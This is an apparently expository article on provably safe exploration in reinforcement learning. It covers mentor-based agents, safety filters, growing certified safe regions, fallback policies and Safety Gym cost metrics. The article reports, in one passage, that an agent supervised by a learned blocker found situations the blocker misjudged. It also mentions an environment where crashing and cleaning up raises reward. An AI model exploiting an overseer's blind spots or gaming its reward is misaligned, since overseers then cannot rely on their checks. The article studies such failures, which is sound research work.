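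The theorem's scope depends on the class of possible worlds. The proof requires the agent to consider it possible, after any number of failures, that the next attempt leads to heaven. A designer who knows that stairs behave the same way every day can exclude such worlds, and the proof then fails. Excluding worlds that change is not enough, though, because the two offices with the unlabelled switch never changed. The remaining worlds must let the agent rule out the benefit of a dangerous action, or recognise the danger, without trying it.

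The theorem concerns an endless run and sets no minimum rate for the attempts. Suppose the agent makes its $n$th attempt at step $2^n$. It then makes 19 attempts in the first million steps, and if each carries a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction, its chance of being destroyed in that time is just under 2 per cent. A thousand attempts would take $2^{1000}$ steps. So although the theorem shows that an agent cannot be both optimal in every computable world and permanently safe in a world that stays dangerous, it does not imply that a particular robot will destroy itself within its working life.

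Bayes-optimal agents escape the theorem because they can decide that a further test is not worth the cost. In an example from the same paper, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 up to some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent's prior gives a probability of one half that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the very first step is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the good time will never come is now at least 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

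$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent stops testing and accepts a small chance of missing a doubled reward forever. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour, given what asymptotic optimality would require.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

Another response is to have someone else take the risks, or at least show the agent which ones to avoid. In a forum post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen advises leaving all exploration to a person or another trusted party.

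The paper's own agent, Mentee, follows this advice. When Mentee explores, it lets a mentor choose the action. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. The more it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite in a technical sense, so it has only a limited amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They also prove that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided its objective gives no weight to the indefinitely distant future. The mentor can be far from optimal, as long as the designers trust them not to cause the disaster in question. For a flying task, the mentor could be a pilot.

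In the experiment, Mentee moved around a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times in four, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step after the agent entered. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. The setting suits Mentee well, since traps were the only danger and the mentor knew where they all were.

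The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it compares Mentee with the mentor from whatever position Mentee has reached. If Mentee rolls down the stairs while acting on its own, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor could do no better from the basement. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have made only exploration safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts on its own beliefs. An agent that asked permission for every action would avoid this if the mentor could recognise and block each danger, as people have done for agents learning Atari games. Cohen and colleagues would prefer such a mentor where one is available, but they doubt that one always is, since a person may avoid danger out of habit without being able to recognise a dangerous plan.

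Kosoy's result, published a year earlier, closes the gap by measuring regret from the beginning, so that falling into a trap counts in full. The agent can delegate any action to an advisor. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take an action that is best in the long run with a probability greater than some $\epsilon$. An advisor who acts almost at random among safe actions would qualify.

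The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. At intervals it samples one in proportion to its current probability and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from both the advisor's choice and its result. The agent drops hypotheses that become very improbable.

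With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent looks ahead roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy proves that regret, as a share of the maximum possible value, is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and that the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Apart from constants, an agent that looks ahead 10,000 steps would have a regret of 0.1 and delegate about 10 times, and one that looks ahead 100 million steps would have a regret of 0.01 and delegate about 100 times. But the constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, five actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a loss of 1 for ordinary, recoverable errors, the bound on regret falls below 100 per cent only when the agent looks ahead more than $10^{14}$ steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The theorem shows that an agent can learn in a world with traps if it gets a little help, but it gives almost no indication of how well a real system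 would do.

### When the agent never sees the same situation twice

An agent can ask about each state or hypothesis in turn if the list is finite. But no two patients are exactly alike, so a surgical robot has to judge when an old answer applies to a new case. Work by Plaut and colleagues from 2024 onwards centres on this judgement.

In the 2024 paper, the agent receives an input at each of $T$ steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action $y$ on input $x$ has a probability $\mu(x, y)$ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

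Plaut and colleagues first prove that a mentor alone does not solve the problem. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average 0.0025 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The mentor knows every safe action, but an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions covers at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It then takes about 450,000 risky actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it. As runs get longer, Plaut and colleagues can choose the number of sections so that any agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

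The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. It also assumes local generalisation, meaning that using the mentor's answer for one input on another adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It takes the action chosen by the weighted candidates if the mentor took that action on a nearby input, and otherwise asks for help. Because the weights make mistakes rare and the distance check limits the added risk of each one, the total regret approaches zero as $T$ grows. The rate of questions also approaches zero.

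That result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. In the later paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Plaut and colleagues extend it to an agent that must also earn reward in a Markov decision process with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They measure regret by comparing the agent's total reward with the mentor's when the two run separately from the same start. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent ends up in hell, the agent's regret is nearly $T$, whereas Mentee's guarantee would allow this outcome. The earlier result helps limit regret because rewards are at most 1 per step, so even a permanent disaster loses at most $T$. If the agent's extra risk of disaster over a million steps is 0.001 in total, its expected loss from disaster is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of the best possible total.

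The mentor again need not be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is reckless. After $T$ steps, the regret and the number of questions both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring other factors, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, the agent would ask on about 3 per cent of steps if $n = 1$ and about 53 per cent if $n = 10$. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, although a good encoding could reduce the number. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which they describe as a major open problem.

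They also want to find cautious learners that don't need a mentor, since one may not always be available. Such a learner might learn from harm that is serious but not final, as a person who has survived food poisoning becomes more careful about what to eat. Their current model doesn't allow for this, because its agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

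## What must be known beforehand for learning to be proved safe

A learner without a mentor can still be provably safe if its designer builds the missing knowledge into the system before training. The designer might provide a mechanism that blocks dangerous actions, a small region known to be safe, or a cautious policy that the agent can fall back on. Each option has drawbacks and can turn out to be wrong.

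### Safety filters

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a typical safety filter as having a monitor, which measures the safety margin of a proposed action, and a fallback policy, which supplies a safe action if the margin is too small.

Suppose the cleaning robot rolls towards the open stairwell at 1 metre per second, can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, and chooses an action every half second. It needs 0.5 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for another half second, it travels 0.5 metres before it starts braking, so it needs 1 metre in total. A filter can therefore allow this only while the edge is more than 1 metre away. If the edge is 0.8 metres away and the agent proposes to keep rolling, the filter applies the brakes instead.

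At 0.3 metres and the same speed, the robot hasn't fallen yet, but no action can save it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* therefore works with $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action is safe in state $s$ if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of such actions. A perfect filter $\phi$ turns the proposed action $a$ into $\phi(s,a)$ so that

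$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The condition on the left makes the filter safe, and the one on the right stops it from blocking anything needlessly.

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that a perfect filter exists, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules do not change. Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges in ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place. If the policy it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with the filter in place, then that policy and the filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

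The proof of safety is short. The agent starts inside $\Omega^*$, and every filtered action keeps it there. To show that safety costs no performance in the limit, the paper treats the filter as part of the environment. An agent that may propose anything, but whose proposals all pass through a perfect filter, has exactly the safe actions at its disposal. For any estimate $V$ of the value of the next state $s'$,

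$$\max_{a \in A}\Bigl\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Bigr\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Bigr\},$$

so the filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions have the same optimal values.

The filter also removes the conflict between safety and the convergence theorem for Q-learning, which requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. The agent can propose rolling down the stairs infinitely often, and the filter makes the robot brake each time.

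This is consistent with the argument about the two offices with the unlabelled switch. A perfect filter blocks the switch in the office with the sprinklers and allows it in the office with the fan, so whoever builds the filter must already know which office the robot is in.

The guarantee of safety fails if the filter lets an unsafe action through or an episode starts outside $\Omega^*$, whereas a filter that is too cautious loses only the guarantee of performance. For example, a filter that keeps the robot 2 metres from the stairwell is safe, but the robot never cleans the floor near the stairs. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) objects that filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration and so lack guarantees of optimality. This is true of filters in general, but the theorem concerns perfect filters, which engineers can seldom build. According to the paper, one exact method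 works only up to about six continuous dimensions, and the paper's own test tasks have 40 and 72.

The tests used a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. Before every action, one filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop within that time. With this filter the car committed no violations in any of five runs of either task. Training lasted 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task.

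A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with CPO or an unfiltered standard learner. Final rewards with either filter were at least as high as with the other two methods. On the circle task, the look-ahead filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent its time on useful driving instead of hitting the wall.

The count of zero violations excludes the work of preparing the filter. The researchers first trained the fallback policy for 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as they used for the goal task, and counted violations only in the later training. They also chose the neural filter's threshold by running the experiment with several values and comparing rewards and violations. This preparation harms nobody in a simulator, but for a real car, someone would need a faithful simulator for both the preparation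 and the look-ahead, or would have to accept collisions while building the filter.

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues had already proved similar results for agents that learn from images. Their filter also keeps every state safe during learning, and if a learner would converge without the filter, it converges to the best policy the filter allows when the filter is used. That policy may be worse than the best safe one if the filter blocks some safe actions, which is why the 2025 theorem requires a perfect filter.

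Hunt and colleagues list four assumptions. An object detector must locate every object that matters for safety to within a known distance. The agent must start in a safe state, and every state it can reach by safe actions must have at least one safe action available. A model of how the robot and the hazards move must cover every way they can actually move. An abstract model of the robot's controller must likewise cover everything the controller can actually do. They call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems.

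Their simplest example shows how much depends on the model of motion. A robot moves at speed $v$ towards an obstacle, can brake at rate $B$ and acts every $T$ seconds. If $g$ is the remaining gap, minus an allowance for errors in the detector, the filter allows acceleration $a$ only if

$$2Bg > v^2 + (a+B)\,(aT^2 + 2Tv).$$

With the cleaning robot's numbers, this rule allows a steady speed when the gap is more than 1 metre, as before, and an acceleration of 1 only when the gap is more than 1.75 metres. A theorem prover can check that any controller obeying the rule never hits the obstacle. Suppose, though, that the floor is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard as the rule assumes. When the robot is just over 1 metre from the stairwell, the filter lets it keep its speed. Half a second later the filter brakes, but the robot now needs 1 metre to stop and has only slightly more than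 0.5 metres left, so it goes over the edge at about 0.7 metres per second.

In four simulated tasks where the assumptions held, Hunt and colleagues' filtered agent took no unsafe actions. Without the filter, the same learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per run (medians over at least four runs). The two agents earned about equal rewards in three of the tasks, and in the fourth, a cruise-control task, the filtered agent earned 967 and the unfiltered one 529. In another task, the researchers made new messes appear whenever the agent hit an obstacle, so it could raise its score by crashing and then cleaning up. The filter prevented these crashes too, so it can keep learning safe even where the reward favours unsafe behaviour.

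Besides a correct formula, a safety filter on a real robot needs fresh estimates of the robot's state with justified error bounds, corrections that are physically possible, and a fallback for when its own calculation fails, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The survey adds that guarantees proved for continuous time do not automatically hold for a controller that acts at intervals or with a delay. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a filter keeps acting outside the conditions its designers planned for, even though it no longer guarantees anything there.

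A designer who has no filter can let the system learn one. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter alongside the task policy on stored experience, which retains earlier unsafe transitions so that the filter does not forget what is dangerous. But the agent has to make those transitions first, so a filter learned this way cannot protect the agent at the start of training.

### Growing a region known to be safe

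Sometimes a designer knows only that a few states or settings are safe, and that safety changes gradually from one point to the next. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin at point $x$, positive where $x$ is safe, and let $L$ be the most the margin can change per metre, called a Lipschitz constant. Measuring the margin at a safe point $x$ then proves that every point closer than $g(x)/L$ is also safe. If the margin is 1.0 and $L$ is 2 per metre, every point closer than 0.5 metres is safe, because the margin must drop by less than 1.0 over that distance.

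*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm based on this idea. The agent starts from a small set of states known to be safe, measures the margin there, adds the states it can certify as safe from those measurements, and repeats the process from the larger set. It adds a state only if it can also reach that state and return through states it can classify as safe.

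The same rule works for machine settings. Suppose the cleaning robot sets its arm height before it leaves the dock each evening, and let $x$ be that height in metres above the lowest position. The margin is $1 - x$ up to a height of 1 metre, where the arm starts to hit the computer screens. The robot is given only $L = 2$, not this formula. Its first measurement, at $x = 0$, certifies heights up to 0.5 metres. There it measures a margin of 0.5, which extends the range to 0.75 metres, and the next measurement extends it to 0.875. Each measurement halves the remaining distance to 1 metre, so the arm gets ever closer to that height but never passes it.

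Above 1.4 metres the arm clears the screens and can dust the tops of the cabinets, which earns the most reward. The robot could raise its arm in the dock and set off without any risk, but it can never certify that height. To certify a height $y$ from a lower height $x$, it needs $g(x) \ge L\,(y - x)$. If the margin is zero or less at some height $z$ in between, then

$$g(x) \le L\,(z - x) < L\,(y - x),$$

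so the measurement always falls short. The robot learns the best policy on its own side of the gap, and that may be much worse than the best safe policy.

Researchers in this area accept the limitation. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the goal as the best point in the largest safe set that the learner can reach from its safe starting point. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) uses as its benchmark the largest set that any safe algorithm with the same knowledge and the same class of policies could reach. On this view, the robot loses reward because it lacks knowledge that a cleverer algorithm could not supply. If someone told the robot that a height of 1.6 metres is safe, it could grow a second safe region from there. With more than one setting to adjust, it might also find a way round the gap.

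Underestimating $L$ can be dangerous. If the margin can change by 4 per metre, a robot that assumes $L = 2$ may try a height of 0.5 metres and find a margin of −1. Too large a value is safe but slows learning. With $L = 10$, the robot needs 29 measurements to get within 5 centimetres of the limit, compared with five for $L = 2$.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) assumes the constant is known, on the grounds that designers know it in many cases. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) does not require it. Its agent uses a statistical model to predict the danger at each new point and treats the point as safe if even a pessimistic prediction stays under the threshold. But the designer still has to set how quickly the predictions may vary with distance, and a wrong setting can make the agent misjudge which points are safe, as a wrong $L$ would. *On the Equilibrium between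 Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses the size of the safe zone and the quality of the agent's model together, by alternating between finding the largest zone that the current model supports and finding the least uncertain model.

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, extends the approach from points to whole policies. It starts with a set of policies that meet the cost limit. It adds a new policy if a pessimistic estimate of the cost of some policy already in the set, plus an allowance for the difference between the two policies, stays within the limit. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task and runs the safe policies from which it expects to learn most. It then maximises reward within the enlarged set. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit and the final policy is nearly the best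 that the agent can reach from its starting policies. A gap between safe policies can therefore keep ActSafe from reaching the best one too.

In two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version without pessimism incurred costs but ended with a higher reward. Tasks with camera images required a neural network as the model, and an untrained network cannot be used to identify safe policies. As and colleagues therefore gave every method 200,000 steps of initial data collection in which violations did not count. After that, ActSafe had much lower safety costs than the other methods. The researchers compare the initial phase to supervised practice under controlled conditions, which is realistic for some robots. In these tests, though, this phase replaced the safe starting set that the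 theorem requires.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

Unlike ActSafe, Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, has no separate exploration phase. It needs a single cautious policy $\hat\pi$, which the designer can train in a simulator or on previously recorded data. The agent also models the environment with several neural networks and measures its uncertainty by how much they disagree.

On a real run, the agent decides before each action $a_t$ whether to hand over to $\hat\pi$. Its pessimistic forecast $Q(s_t, a_t)$ covers the further cost if it took that action and then left everything to $\hat\pi$, with an extra charge wherever the networks disagree. If $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$, the agent takes its own action only if

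$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

and otherwise $\hat\pi$ acts. As long as the forecasts really are pessimistic, the agent can always hand over at the next step and still finish within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 3.5. The agent expects a further cost of 0.6 and adds 1.0 for uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 5.1, so the cautious policy takes over. If more training improves the agent's model and it adds only 0.3 for uncertainty in the same situation, the total is 4.4 and it may go ahead.

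Between real runs, the agent trains its next policy inside the model, where mistakes do no damage. This training is optimistic, giving the agent a bonus for visiting situations where the networks disagree. An imagined episode ends wherever the real agent would have to hand over to the cautious policy $\hat\pi$, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what $\hat\pi$ would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid a handover wherever it can safely do better on its own. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the agent kept triggering the cautious policy and incurring high costs in two tasks.

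The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The cautious policy must respect the limit under every version of the environment that fits the initial knowledge, and from every state it must cost no more than the optimal policy would. Dynamics, rewards and costs must change at limited, known rates, random disturbances must follow a Gaussian distribution, and the model's error bars must contain the truth. Then, with high probability, every episode respects the limit and the regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

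$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}.$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much the agent can learn about the dynamics from roughly $N \log N$ observations. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly, the average regret per episode tends to zero. If it grew as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound would be proportional to $N$ and would no longer show that the agent approaches the best policy.

This guarantee compares the agent with the best safe policy for the whole problem, whereas ActSafe's covers only the policies reachable from the starting set. The stronger result depends on the stronger assumption about $\hat\pi$. Because the cautious policy incurs no more cost than the optimal one from any state, the optimal policy triggers fewer handovers as the uncertainty shrinks.

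Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, after training the cautious policies under different physics. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and matched or beat every competing method that also did so. They then trained a real remote-controlled car, which chose its actions 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of its cautious policy and kept its average cost within the limit throughout. The cost of a collision rose with the car's kinetic energy, so the car may have touched a tyre and still stayed within the limit.

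The practical version has no proven error bars and relies instead on the disagreement between the networks. If they all make the same mistake, the handover comes too late. In the example with a limit of 5, if the agent has a cost of 3.5 so far and forecasts 0.9 more, but the true further cost is 3, the episode ends at 6.5. In simulation, SOOPER withstood random disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest possible action, which broke the Gaussian assumption. Wendl and colleagues attribute this to the caution of the starting policy. If that policy is unsafe on the real machine, handing control to it offers no protection.

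### When the filter comes off

A safe learning process does not guarantee a safe policy either. When an agent trains with a filter, the machine's behaviour depends on both, and the agent's policy may be dangerous without the filter.

Suppose the filter stops the cleaning robot whenever it tries to roll forward at the top of the stairs. Choosing to roll forward then has the same consequences and earns the same reward as choosing to stop, so the agent may choose each half the time. The robot can train for a million steps without a fall. If the owner then removes the filter, and the robot would reach the top of the stairs ten times in an evening unless it fell first, its chance of falling on the first evening is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9 per cent.

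Hunt and colleagues recognised this problem. They replace an unsafe action with a random safe one instead of a fixed one. They expect that the agent will probably learn to avoid proposing unsafe actions, because the results are unpredictable, but they do not prove that it will.

Another option is to keep the filter after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it, but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training, because the task policy learns to work with that filter and avoid needless corrections. The 2025 theorem also applies only if the policy keeps the filter it was trained with.

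Keeping the filter can be expensive, since some filters solve an optimisation problem at every step. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, therefore train the policy to do without one. Their filter, which they call a safety guide, shifts the agent's proposed distribution of actions as little as safety requires. The agent pays a penalty in proportion to the size of the shift:

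$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{distance between the proposed and the corrected distribution}.$$

Without the penalty, the agent has little incentive to correct its own unsafe proposals. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that when the penalty is included, an optimal policy needs essentially no correction in the situations it meets. They assume that the machine's dynamics are linear and that the designer knows them exactly.

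They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, which had to hover close to the ground. The theorem allows an expected share $\epsilon$ of unsafe states during training. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.01, which could mean 10,000 unsafe states in a million steps. By shrinking the permitted region slightly, they avoided unsafe states for a million steps. After they removed the guide, the policy still flew for the full 250 steps of an episode. But they report only the best five of ten runs, so the result doesn't show how often the training fails.

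Training may fall short of the optimal policy, so Pfrommer and colleagues suggest checking the learned policy before removing the guide. The designer can compute how much the guide would still correct the policy in any part of the state space, and so find where the policy remains dangerous.

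## Simulation experiments that count harm during training

In a simulator, researchers can count every unsafe step a learner takes without anyone getting hurt. They can then compare the number of unsafe steps in an episode under the final policy with the total for the whole training run. An experiment helps to answer whether a safe policy implies safe learning only if it reports both numbers.

Suppose the cleaning robot trains for 1,000 evenings, breaks a vase on each of the first 100 and never breaks one again. Another robot learns nothing and breaks a vase on one evening in ten. Both break about 100 vases during training, but only the first ends with a safe policy. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell the two robots apart, and one who saw only how the final policies performed would not know that the first robot had broken 100 vases.

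Until 2019 researchers had no agreed way to report harm during training. According to Ray and colleagues, some compared cost curves by eye and preferred algorithms with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted every entry into an undesired state. Ray and colleagues favour counting, and want the count to cover everything the agent did in training, not only its behaviour in separate test episodes.

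### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to make such counts comparable. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing it, describes the long-term aim as a self-driving car that can learn to avoid accidents without having any.

The suite has 18 simulated environments with safety costs, which combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. One robot is a point that turns and moves on a flat surface, another is a car with two driven wheels, and the third, Doggo, has four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. Depending on the environment, the robot must keep out of hazard zones and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout before every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

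An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the limit is an average total cost of 25 per episode. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Each environment had three runs, which differed only in their random seed.

Ray and colleagues measure the safety of a whole run by its cost rate:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost incurred in training}}{\text{number of steps taken}}.$$

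If the average training episode exactly meets the limit, the cost rate is $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$. A run of 10 million steps can meet this target and still include 250,000 unsafe steps.

The experiments compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that change the policy by a small amount at each update, and here they were trained without regard to cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable penalty for cost, and CPO is designed to keep every update within the cost limit. The table gives averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, relative to PPO, so PPO scores 1 in each column.

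| Algorithm | Final policy's return | Final policy's cost above the limit | Cost rate over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The final policies of the two Lagrangian methods had only about 2 or 3 per cent of PPO's excess cost, but their cost rates over the training run were about a quarter of PPO's. The cost rate includes the 25 unsafe steps that the limit permits, while excess cost excludes them, so the gap between the two columns does not measure the harm done while learning a safe policy.

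Suppose PPO incurs a cost of 100 in every episode. A learner that incurs exactly 25 in every episode never breaks the limit, and it has an excess of 0 and a relative cost rate of 0.25. A learner that incurs 100 per episode in the first tenth of the run and 16.7 after that gets the same two scores, although it breaks the limit by a wide margin in every early episode.

Averaging over environments makes the figures even harder to interpret. A learner exactly at the limit has a relative cost rate of 0.5 where PPO incurs a cost of 50 per episode, but 0.1 where PPO incurs 250. An average of 0.245 therefore does not show whether the Lagrangian runs kept to the limit. Checking this requires the unnormalised cost rate in each environment, which Ray and colleagues plot against a line at 0.025. If a curve ends above the line, the average cost per training episode exceeded the limit, even if the final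 policy is safe.

CPO's results are hardly relevant to the question, because its final policies also far exceeded the cost limit. The Lagrangian results on Doggo have a different weakness, which is that the robot learned nothing useful. On the six Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian ended close to the permitted cost but with a return of 0.0, whereas plain PPO learned to walk. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate during training was still 22 per cent of PPO's, so the robot did harm while it trained.

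Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". It allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but they concede that a much longer run can average away early harm. For example, a learner that incurs a cost of 200 in each of its first 500 episodes and 10 in each of the next 9,500 has a cost rate of 0.0195. That is under the target, even though each of the first 500 episodes had eight times the allowed cost. If the learner trains for another 90,000 episodes at a cost of 10 each, the rate drops to about 0.011.

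The cost rate also doesn't show whether unsafe steps occur in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps. A robot that enters 25 hazard zones for one step each and a robot that stands in one zone for 25 steps have the same cost, but their longest series are 1 and 25 steps. The measure is useful for harm that builds up with exposure, such as overheating, but much less useful for harm that happens at first contact, such as breaking a vase.

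### Networks that forget disasters

The Safety Gym results led Ray and colleagues to doubt how far standard methods could reduce harm during training. A model-free learner improves its policy from experience without building a model of the environment. Ray and colleagues argue that if it also discards its experience after each update, it has to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. They therefore saw more promise in learners with a memory or a model.

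A memory doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton and colleagues, 2016) describes why: once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops collecting examples of it. Suppose the cleaning robot's memory holds its latest 500,000 steps and an evening lasts 1,000. After 500 evenings without a fall, the memory contains no falls. The robot's neural network continues to learn from harmless evenings, and since every update changes the whole network, its estimates for the top of the stairs can drift until they favor rolling forward again. The robot then falls, relearns to avoid the stairs, and later forgets again.

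A network may have to relearn to avoid the same disaster several times, causing harm each time, unlike the learner in the earlier two-action example, which kept a separate estimate for each action. To address this, Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts how close the agent is to a disaster and lowers the value of dangerous situations accordingly. This can make repeated disasters rarer, but the second network needs examples of disasters to learn from.

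In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent every catastrophe during training, including the first. For about four hours, a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked actions that would have led to a catastrophe. A second network, the blocker, learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over. The scheme prevented all catastrophes that were simple to recognise, without spoiling the agent's learning. It reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them, partly because the agent found situations that the blocker misjudged. Saunders and colleagues also concluded that the scheme would require an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments.

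Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, but later work built on their ideas. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues replaced the human overseer with a learned, deliberately cautious estimate of how unsafe each state is. They proved an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, their agent had far fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods, though it still had some.

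### A safe final policy after unsafe training

The clearest separation between a safe final policy and a safe training run comes from safe set actor-critic (SSAC), which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They designed it for a limit of zero violations, which ordinary methods struggle with because their cost signal is usually 1 when the robot touches an obstacle and 0 until then. Once a policy is completely safe, the signal disappears, and the learner gradually loses what it had learned about the danger.

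SSAC uses a signal that rises before any contact. For a robot at distance $x$ from an obstacle, approaching it at speed $v$, the settings in the paper give a safety index of

$$\phi = 0.04 + x_{\min}^2 - x^2 + v,$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest acceptable distance. An action must keep the index below zero, or reduce it if it is already above zero. Suppose $x_{\min}$ is 0.5 and the robot is at a distance of 1. At a speed of 0.5 the index is −0.21, which is acceptable. At a speed of 1 it is 0.29, so the robot must slow down although it is still twice the minimum distance away. The agent learns how its actions change the index, and it can do this from near approaches as well as from collisions.

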